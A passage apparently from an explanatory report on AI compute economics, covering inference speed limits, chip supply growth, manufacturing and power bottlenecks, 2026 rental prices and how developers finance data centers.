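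New chips have raised this ceiling slowly. In Erdil's model, the top speed for Llama 3 70B goes from 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. One reason may be that the delay before the first byte arrives from GPU memory hasn't improved at all, even though memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold per generation, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Software has recently brought larger gains. The TileRT engine compiles all the steps of writing a token into one continuously running program, so that computing, reading and messaging overlap as much as possible. It reached up to 500 tokens a second per user with a 744-billion-parameter model on a single server of Nvidia B200 chips, about three times the speed of conventional software on newer GB300 systems. The limits Erdil calculated for ordinary software on H100s are therefore not fixed.

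A company with ten times the chips can easily run ten times as many copies of a model and handle more requests in parallel. This helps if the work divides into separate pieces, but if each step depends on the one before, the work takes nearly as long as it did with fewer chips.

### The price of speed

Erdil's full model puts all of these limits together:

time per token = communication and start-up delays + max(bytes read/memory bandwidth, FLOP/peak FLOP/s)

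The bytes and FLOP here are per chip. The model also excludes any arrangement that doesn't fit in memory. A program then tries many group sizes and batch sizes to find the fastest arrangement at each cost per token.

If the links between chips could carry unlimited data, the fastest arrangement would cost only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Real links have limited bandwidth, which makes the gap much larger. Chips exchange more data as the batch grows, so a provider that wants speed has to use a smaller batch, and then fewer users share the cost of each pass over the weights.

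In Erdil's model, 8 H100s rented at $2 an hour each run Llama 3.1 405B at 61 tokens a second for each of 58 simultaneous requests, at a cost of $1.31 per million tokens. The maximum speed is 122 tokens a second, on 48 chips. If those chips serve a single request, the cost is about $220 per million tokens, or roughly 170 times as much for double the speed. That maximum is calculated without regard to cost, and a provider willing to go slightly slower would pay far less.

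Market prices and speeds in 2024 broadly supported the model. Even its simple version came within about a factor of two of the speeds of the fastest commercial services for two Llama 3 models. But to explain the speeds providers chose, Erdil had to assume that customers value a token in proportion to about the cube of its speed, an exponent chosen to fit the data.

Much newer hardware shows the same trade-off between total output and speed for each user. In November 2026 the benchmarking group MLCommons published results for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 chips from the generation after Blackwell. With 1,536 requests at once, the rack produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32, and some users waited more than nine seconds for an answer to begin. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, about five times as many, but total output fell by about 98%, to 804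 tokens a second.

### The Inference Performance Index

FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's alternative, the Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once in agentic work, where an AI system takes many steps and carries a long record of the earlier ones.

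The Russian technology site iXBT described the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In the standard workload, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already stored, and the model processes about 1,000 new tokens. The estimate accounts for arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips and whether the chip supports low-precision numbers. Kimi K2.6 stores 35 kilobytes per token, so a context that long takes about 9 GB. An H100 could hold at most eight of them, leaving no room for the model's weights.

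By this measure, a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s or 8 H200s, although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s of an H100. Since the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, these ratios imply that better memory alone makes a chip about three times as useful for this work. The links between chips also matter. Nexithon Technologies notes that the same Blackwell Ultra silicon scores about 1.9 times as high per chip in groups of 72 as in groups of 8.

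Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their total capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for about 73% of the agentic capacity but half of the compute.

That growth is in what the hardware could do if the software used it well. The index leaves out how mature a chip's software is, and when Epoch AI tested the index with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. The growth also depends on the workload, and one made up of short questions would rely less on memory and probably bring the two growth rates closer together. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold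 a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the total, and moving from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin VR200 increases capacity per chip only about 2.2 times.

### Training on many chips

Training large models takes many chips too, partly because the models don't fit in one chip's memory and partly because a run that would take months on a few machines has to finish in days or weeks. In the November 2026 round of the industry's main training benchmark, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, Nvidia's largest entry used 10,240 GB300s, Google's used 8,192 of its latest TPUs, and AMD's used 128 chips. Hardwareluxx says AMD's entry was smaller because its current chips lack the fast links that come with its next generation.

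Data reaches a chip more slowly the farther away it is stored. An H100 reads its own memory at about 3,350 GB a second, but it receives data from other chips in the same server at 450 GB a second and from chips in other servers at 50 GB a second. Engineers therefore split each matrix among chips that are close together. Groups of chips that are farther apart each hold a full copy of the model and train on different text, then average their adjustments to the model at the end of every step.

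Training tolerates delay better than inference does, because each step handles so much text that there is time to break a message between chips into pieces and compute on the first while the rest are still arriving. Nvidia used this overlap to train a model with two trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300s, as iXBT reported in *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). Each chip kept 98.2% of its speed when the cluster grew from 4,096 chips to 12,288, but that figure leaves out the losses that both cluster sizes share. Each chip averaged 1,060 trillion FLOP/s, about a fifth of its 8-bit peak or two fifths of its 16-bit peak.

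Better software can also make the same hardware faster. On unchanged chips, Nvidia's results in the benchmark improved by 20% to 85%, depending on the task, and AMD's by about 20%. Much of the software work goes into kernels, small programs that each carry out a single operation on a particular kind of chip.

### Training across distant sites

Spreading a training run over several distant sites would let a developer use chips and electricity wherever they are available, but the main obstacle is the capacity of the connection between sites. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model is trained at two sites, with two bytes for each adjustment, over a link that carries 50 GB a second, the same rate as one H100's network card. Each exchange moves 140 GB each way and takes 2.8 seconds. If the chips finish a training step in 2 seconds, the link limits the speed of training. Adding chips at both sites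 shortens the computation but does not speed up the exchange.

A company can lay a faster link between its sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centers in 2023, exchanging adjustments at every step. A company can also exchange adjustments less often, with each site training its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine the results. With an exchange every 100 steps, the link in the example would be busy for 2.8 seconds in every 200. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and merging them can lose some of what each has learned.

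This loss can be negligible for small models. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers found that eight groups of chips using a method called DiLoCo could train a model about as well as fully synchronized chips while communicating 500 times less. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the 6ND rule, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of a 10^25 FLOP run. Training over ordinary internet connections is therefore practical at that size, but a frontier model has far more parameters to send and far more chips that would sit idle during the transfer.

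## How fast is the supply of compute growing, and what holds it back?

A developer can spread a training run over several sites only if it has the chips to fill them. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, roughly three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers had not yet switched all of them on. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

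### Two estimates of growth

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the compute of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Its January 2026 estimate was 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months.

Both figures come from quarterly sales, so they differ mostly because they cover different years. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was ramping up the H100 to meet the demand that followed ChatGPT. Only the January estimate includes that surge, so October's figure of 2.5 is the better guide to current growth.

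The total stock of chips can grow at a different rate from sales. In 2025 the stock tripled, while buyers added 2.7 times as much compute as they had in 2024. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Its growth had already slowed to 2.6 times a year by the middle of 2026.

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates sales by dividing revenue by an estimated average price for Nvidia and AMD, using analysts' counts for Huawei, and relying mostly on the size of known data centers for Amazon. The quarterly figures are also uneven. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its newest generation, when Epoch AI made its October estimate, so the latest quarters may reflect a lull between generations. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million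 H100-equivalents of compute in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It shipped only 65% more chips, but they were more powerful.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, because the number of chips in each system and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

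### Who uses the compute

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published several years of figures for its computing capacity, which it reports as electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Compute rose 17-fold in two years while power rose about ninefold, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

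| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for other things, such as ranking posts in feeds, and do not publish the split. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million probably running then. A leading developer's compute can therefore grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center in Tennessee.

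### The largest data centers

The size of the largest single site matters because training works best when the chips are close together. Epoch AI estimates that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 80,000 H100-equivalents to a projected 1.1 million in July 2026 at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. It doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027, and it expects Meta's Hyperion to reach about 3.7 million in January 2028. If those dates hold, the record would grow by a factor of only about 2.2 a year between mid-2026 and the start of 2028.

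Epoch AI estimates that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record was 237 megawatts (MW) in August 2024. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks first a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its capacity is about 1,037 MW, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2 has slightly less power but more compute, because its chips are more efficient. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which would be a doubling time of about 16 months.

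### Making the chips

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer, on which a factory builds up circuits layer by layer. The layers have to go on in order, so the work takes months however many wafers the factory handles at once. In Epoch AI's model, the processor part of a chip, called the logic, leaves the wafer factory's queue about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the most advanced logic manufacturing.

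In 2025, the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output. The rest went into phones, personal computers and other products, so AI companies could get more by outbidding other buyers. Much of the early growth came from redirecting existing capacity to AI. Before ChatGPT, chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, and factories can switch between designs fairly easily. Once AI chips take most of the advanced output, further growth will need new factories. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

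The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the logic to its memory. TSMC mounts the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries thousands of short connections, more than ordinary packaging can fit. This happens about eight weeks before shipment. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's output. TSMC raised its capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and the shortage then eased.

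High-bandwidth memory is now the tightest limit on compute supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). It consists of very thin chips stacked and connected by vertical wires. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* attributes the difficulty of expanding memory supply to stacking and joining the chips, which becomes more demanding with each generation. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in quantity. Each AI chip also needs more of it than before. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200.

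The four designers used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the machines that print the circuits. These offers are strong evidence of a shortage, since customers would have little reason to pay for a supplier's factory if they could order more memory. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years, because AI chips such as Rubin are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

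### Power, buildings and consent

The finished chips need electricity. Epoch AI compared the power needed to run all the AI chips sold by late 2025, including cooling and networking, with New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. Chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, if the chips sold each year provide 2.5 times as much compute as those sold the year before, they still need about 1.8 times as much power.

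Chip companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so at 2.5-fold growth they would sell about 33 million in 2026. By a rough calculation, those chips would need about 28 GW at Colossus 2's efficiency, not counting cooling. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted just over 23 GW of data center capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, for all purposes. Builders have started more sites since, but power and buildings may be close behind memory as limits on growth.

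Some evidence suggests that power and data centers are already a tighter limit than chips. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* (2025) reports that the largest cloud companies named capacity as their limiting factor in every quarterly earnings call of 2025. But capacity can mean chips as well as power. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, so at least at that company, finished chips did not sit unused for long.

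Connecting a large site to the grid is slow because the utility first has to study whether its lines can carry the load, which for a 1 GW site is about as much electricity as a million US homes use. The utility may then have to build substations and transmission lines, which need land, permits and equipment. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. In the first half of 2026, developers of the largest proposed sites still planned to run them entirely off the grid, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026).

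Construction itself is fairly quick. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the large US sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network takes about 150 days after the roof is finished. The first buildings on a campus can start operating while others are still under construction.

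All of this assumes the local community lets the project go ahead. Developers usually need zoning changes and water and air permits, which residents can challenge. A refusal today would have little effect on supply in 2027, because most sites opening that year are already under construction.

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so local opposition there matters, especially for later sites. Developers can still look for friendlier towns or build abroad. By Uptime Intelligence's count, North America's share of proposed power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026.

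### From a decision to working compute

Suppose a developer decides in December 2026 to add 1 GW of compute. If it has reserved the chips and has a powered building ready, the chips can be made from new wafers in about 16 weeks and installed in a few weeks to a few months, so the compute arrives in the spring or summer of 2027. If it has the building but no chips on order, it may have to wait until 2028 for memory. If it still has to build the site, the 1 GW is likely to come online between late 2027 and mid-2030. A new chip factory might not add to the supply until around 2030.

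Long lead times also force developers to predict demand further ahead. If a developer wants its compute to grow fivefold a year and chips take one year to arrive, it has to order five times its present capacity today. If chips take three years, it has to order 125 times its present capacity, long before it knows whether customers will want it. Few companies or lenders would take that risk.

The alternative is to build in steps and see how each one pays off before ordering the next. If each step is ten times as large as the last and takes 17 months, compute grows fivefold a year. If each step takes 30 months, it grows 2.5-fold a year. Second and Ho (2025) argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that growth will slow because lead times get longer as projects get larger.

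### Can training compute keep growing fivefold a year?

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year, twice as fast as chip sales are growing now. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would occupy about 260,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days if the chips reached 25% of their peak speed, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume.

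The table below continues the fivefold trend from there, assuming that running compute grows 2.5 times a year from 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Middle of | Training run | H100-equivalents busy for 90 days | Share of all running AI compute | Largest single site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.3 million | 5% | 1.1 million |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 6.5 million | 10% | 1.1 million |
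| 2028 | 6.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 33 million | 21% | 3.7 million |
| 2029 | 3.1 × 10^29 FLOP | 163 million | 41% | no estimate |

A single training run on this trend would need slightly more compute than the largest site could supply in 2026, and about six times as much in 2027. Developers would have to link several sites, train for longer or use their chips more efficiently.

The share of the world's compute that a run would need is harder to get around. In mid-2027 one run would take 10% of all running AI compute, nearly as much as OpenAI used for everything at the end of 2025. Developers also need chips for experiments and for customers, and Epoch AI found that customers' demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. A developer that put a third of its chips into the run would need 31% of the world's running compute in mid-2027 and 62% a year later.

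Training for 180 days at 35% utilization would need only about a third as many chips, which would delay the problem by about a year and a half. If supply grew at the 3.3-fold rate of the January estimate, a single run would reach 10% of running compute in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. But as long as supply grows more slowly than training compute, these changes would only delay the slowdown.

### Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts

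The optimistic case assumes that the leading developers will take a larger share of the world's compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that the leading company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027, from around 500,000 H100-equivalents. About tenfold would come from growth in the world's stock, and the rest from the company's growing share of it.

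So far this forecast looks reasonable. It implies about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2027, which matches 2.5-fold annual growth from 16 million. OpenAI would have to grow its compute 3.4-fold a year to reach the projected 20 million by then, and it has recently been growing it fourfold a year. OpenAI also expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, and compute per watt improves as much as it did between 2023 and 2025, it would have about 20 million H100-equivalents.

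Even then, a 90-day run on a third of those chips would come to about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2027. The fivefold trend reaches that size in mid-2027, so training compute would be about six months behind the trend. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined power, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays between chips, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. A run of that size would be 400 times as large as the Grok 4 run, and reaching it in mid-2030 would require growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

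In the pessimistic case, the leading developers' compute growth slows once they can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the total, and that their compute grows fourfold a year while the total triples. They would hold 80% within five years, or in about three if the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as it has lately. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's unless spending on chips and data centers more than doubled every year, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

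Epoch AI expects progress to continue after that point, since chips would still improve and constant spending would still add to the stock of compute. But the growth of training compute would fall from about fivefold a year toward 2.5-fold. The slowdown would probably begin in 2027 or 2028, about when compute growth slows in the OpenAI projection that Whitfill and colleagues used. At a slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural log of compute, extra training compute would contribute about 6 points a year, down from about 10.5.

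## What does it cost to get more compute?

A developer that wants a larger share of the world's chips has to outbid other buyers, and this competition raised prices in 2026. By autumn, almost every Nvidia chip cost more to rent than it had in January, including models several years old. The size of the increase depends on the kind of deal, because the same chip can rent for $4 an hour from one seller and $15 from another.

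### Four ways to get chips

| Way | Money needed first | Commitment | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | The whole price, often borrowed | The owner bears any fall in the chips' value | Months to years, including power and a building |
| Contract of one to five years | Up to about 30% of the total | Rent for the full term | Several months when supply is tight |
| Spot or on-demand rental | Almost none | A few hours | None, if any chips are free |
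| Investment from a cloud provider | None | Shares, often alongside large purchases from the investor | Capacity arrives in stages |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of one gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a report on the Chinese market, lists a server with eight H100s at 3.4 million yuan, though SMM warns that this is a single quote. The highest rent for the same server was 85,000 yuan a month, so the purchase price equals 40 months' rent at that rate. Buying therefore suits someone who expects to keep the server busy for well over three years, since the owner also pays for power and space.

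Most compute is rented on contracts of six months or longer. In SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the typical four- to five-year deal covers 50 or 100 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The provider can borrow against the signed contract. Small customers used to get easier terms, but the shortage ended that. CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% toward the end of 2025 and started asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that cloud providers often want as much as 30% up front, and sometimes a guarantor who will pay if the customer can't. Renting eight H100s for three years at $2.35 an hour each costs $494,000, so a customer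 paying 30% up front would owe $148,000 at the start.

A long commitment doesn't always bring much of a discount. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* compares two offers for H100 servers in China, and the five-year offer was only 3.4% cheaper per month than the one-year offer.

Customers rent spot and on-demand compute by the hour. On-demand sellers tend to keep posted prices steady for long periods and then change them in jumps, so the first sign of a shortage is that they run out of capacity to rent. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17% to 21% on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

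A developer can also raise money from a company that sells compute. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Google would invest $40 billion to help it meet its computing needs, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. But Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion for TPU capacity by July 2033, nearly three times that investment.

### Rental prices in 2026

Published prices differ because they describe different deals. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month about one-year H100 rentals. The data company Ornn tracks spot prices. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites rates from Silicon Data, another price tracker, but doesn't specify the type of contract.

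| Measure | Chip | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis index, one-year contract | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | SemiAnalysis |
| Silicon Data rental rate | H100 | Just under $2 (January) | Close to $3 (August) | iXBT |
| Silicon Data rental rate | B200 | Just under $5 (January) | $5.50–5.80 (August) | iXBT |
| Ornn index, spot | Blackwell | $2.75 (February) | $4.08 (April) | Hindustan Times |
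| Nebius list price, on demand | H100 | $3.85 (September) | $4.50 (October) | Asianet Newsable |
| Nebius list price, on demand | B200 | $7.15 (September) | $8.50 (October) | Asianet Newsable |

In Ornn's data, spot rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, then began to recover in April and May. Rents on one-year H100 contracts were already rising in January, so the shortage probably reached the contract market first.

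The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to compare chip rents in October and January. Two news sites report that the rent for an H200 more than doubled, but they give different figures. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, while iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports 143%, 111% and 54%. One of the sites may have mixed up two sets of numbers, because Asianet Newsable gives 143% as the amount by which one chip's rent exceeded what normal depreciation would predict.

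Some prices started to fall in mid-October. In late November, SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, cut its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). It also began offering 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, when Ornn's price was $6.53. SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on those chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says Anthropic will probably keep renting and may want another 10 gigawatts (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*).

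SemiAnalysis sees the start of a broader cooldown. New Street Research, an investment research firm quoted in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), thinks SpaceX only brought small customers' prices close to what large ones already paid. That explains the SpaceX cut well, but not why Ornn's prices also fell, by 24% for the B300 since mid-October and 16% for the H200 since early November. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some startups may have rented more servers than they can use. JPMorgan also estimated in June that chip companies would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

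### Why older chips became more expensive

SemiAnalysis found H100 contracts renewing at the rate customers had agreed to two or three years earlier, with some renewals running through 2028. Most analysts had expected H100 rents to fall as Nvidia shipped more Blackwell chips, which do the same work for less money. But customers who couldn't get Blackwells rented H100s instead, and H100s are still the best value for some training jobs. AI companies that already had H100 and H200 clusters also renewed their leases, which kept those chips off the market.

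Memory prices also rose sharply in January 2026, and server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost of the memory. Some cloud companies then delayed or dropped purchases, leaving fewer new chips to compete with the old ones.

Better software also played a part, because more efficient models do more useful work in each hour on an old chip, so customers will pay more for that hour.

The hourly cost of owning a chip depends on how long it keeps its value. An H100 bought for $34,000 costs its owner about $1.29 per hour if it is worthless after three years and $0.65 if it lasts six, not counting electricity and other running costs. Critics used to fault cloud companies for assuming six years. The assumption looks reasonable at 2026 rents, though a glut in 2027 could change that.

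### Rationing

AI companies compete hard for users and were reluctant to raise prices, so many rationed compute instead. OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was giving up projects "because we don't have enough compute." In late March, Anthropic limited how much customers could use Claude on weekday mornings, California time. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) reports that GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant and that Windsurf, another coding tool, replaced credits with daily and weekly quotas. GitHub then stopped accepting new subscribers.

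Customers also lost service. Anthropic's interface for developers was up 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, which means nearly 23 hours of outages. The 99.99% that business software companies commonly promise would allow 13 minutes.

Small buyers had the most trouble finding chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Arcee, a startup that makes open models, lost a deal for compute when its partner's data center ran late. Y Combinator, which funds young startups, opened its own cluster in July 2026 after one of its companies couldn't find a suitable contract for 120 GPUs. Some buyers reserve more than they need as insurance, which makes the shortage worse for others.

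Teams within the same company also compete for compute. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, Shazeer told a team that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times, Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation process, and Demis Hassabis has complained that long-term research gets too little compute. TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can’t compete* reports that Musk has demanded that some SpaceX engineers explain every week how they use their GPUs.

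Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that went to serving customers, as calculated in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use, even though Anthropic says demand exceeds its compute. Revenue was nearly seven times the cost of serving customers. If extra customers would have paid at anything like that rate, using compute for research cost Anthropic much more in lost sales than in rent.

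### Epoch AI's analysis of a compute crunch

In May 2026, Epoch AI asked whether the world's chips could keep up with demand for tokens. The roughly 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. If they all ran Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens a second, Epoch AI estimated, they could generate about 6 billion tokens a second with 25,000-token prompts, which are typical of coding agents, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. It expects these figures to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

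Demand is much less certain. One of Epoch AI's estimates is based on how much AI software engineers use. Some at Apple may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens at Kimi's prices. Meta's employees averaged roughly a million output tokens a day each, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers used it as heavily as people at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

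The chips could meet even the high figure with 25,000-token prompts, but with 128,000-token prompts they would fall short by a factor of eight. Demand also seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the tokens that Google and other providers process. At those growth rates, demand would overtake the supply for 25,000-token prompts within about five months if it starts at 4 billion, or in a little over three years if it starts at 200 million.

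Epoch AI concluded that a crunch was probably near, and that tokens from large models would become more expensive while ordinary users moved to smaller ones. So far, chips have become more expensive but tokens haven't. Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to figures Parekh cites. Anthropic credits its cuts partly to better efficiency. Epoch AI had allowed for such gains. Its estimate holds the model fixed, but providers keep finding cheaper ways to serve a model of the same quality. Its figure for demand growth may also include many tokens from small, cheap models.

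### Borrowing against future demand

Even a successful AI company can't pay for several gigawatts of compute out of its profits. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI examined how Anthropic raised the money. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, investors had committed almost $50 billion in debt.

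About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

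Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the $24 billion that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On the $24 billion, the lower rate saves about $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that saving, because the supported lenders are also first in line for repayment.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity, where Google supports the rent. Together, the two types of debt come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Huang's figure even though it excludes any of the developers' own money.

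Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for the leading companies. Revenue growth supports this: by Epoch AI's count, the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. But lenders accepted the risk partly because Broadcom and Google backed it, and a startup without such a supplier has to find the 30% itself. Cloud executives in a 2025 discussion reported by The Information concluded instead that capital was the main bottleneck. Their companies borrow heavily to buy chips, so they see the difficulty firsthand.

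Anthropic is at risk because most of its costs are fixed and its revenue could fall. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic has signed deals that could cost around $800 billion by 2036. It can leave the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it doesn't use the chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once all the compute is delivered. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion, up 45% in three months. Two more quarters of that growth would take the annual rate past $103 billion, but a sharp slowdown would leave Anthropic paying for chips its customers don't need.

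### An agent that pays its own rent

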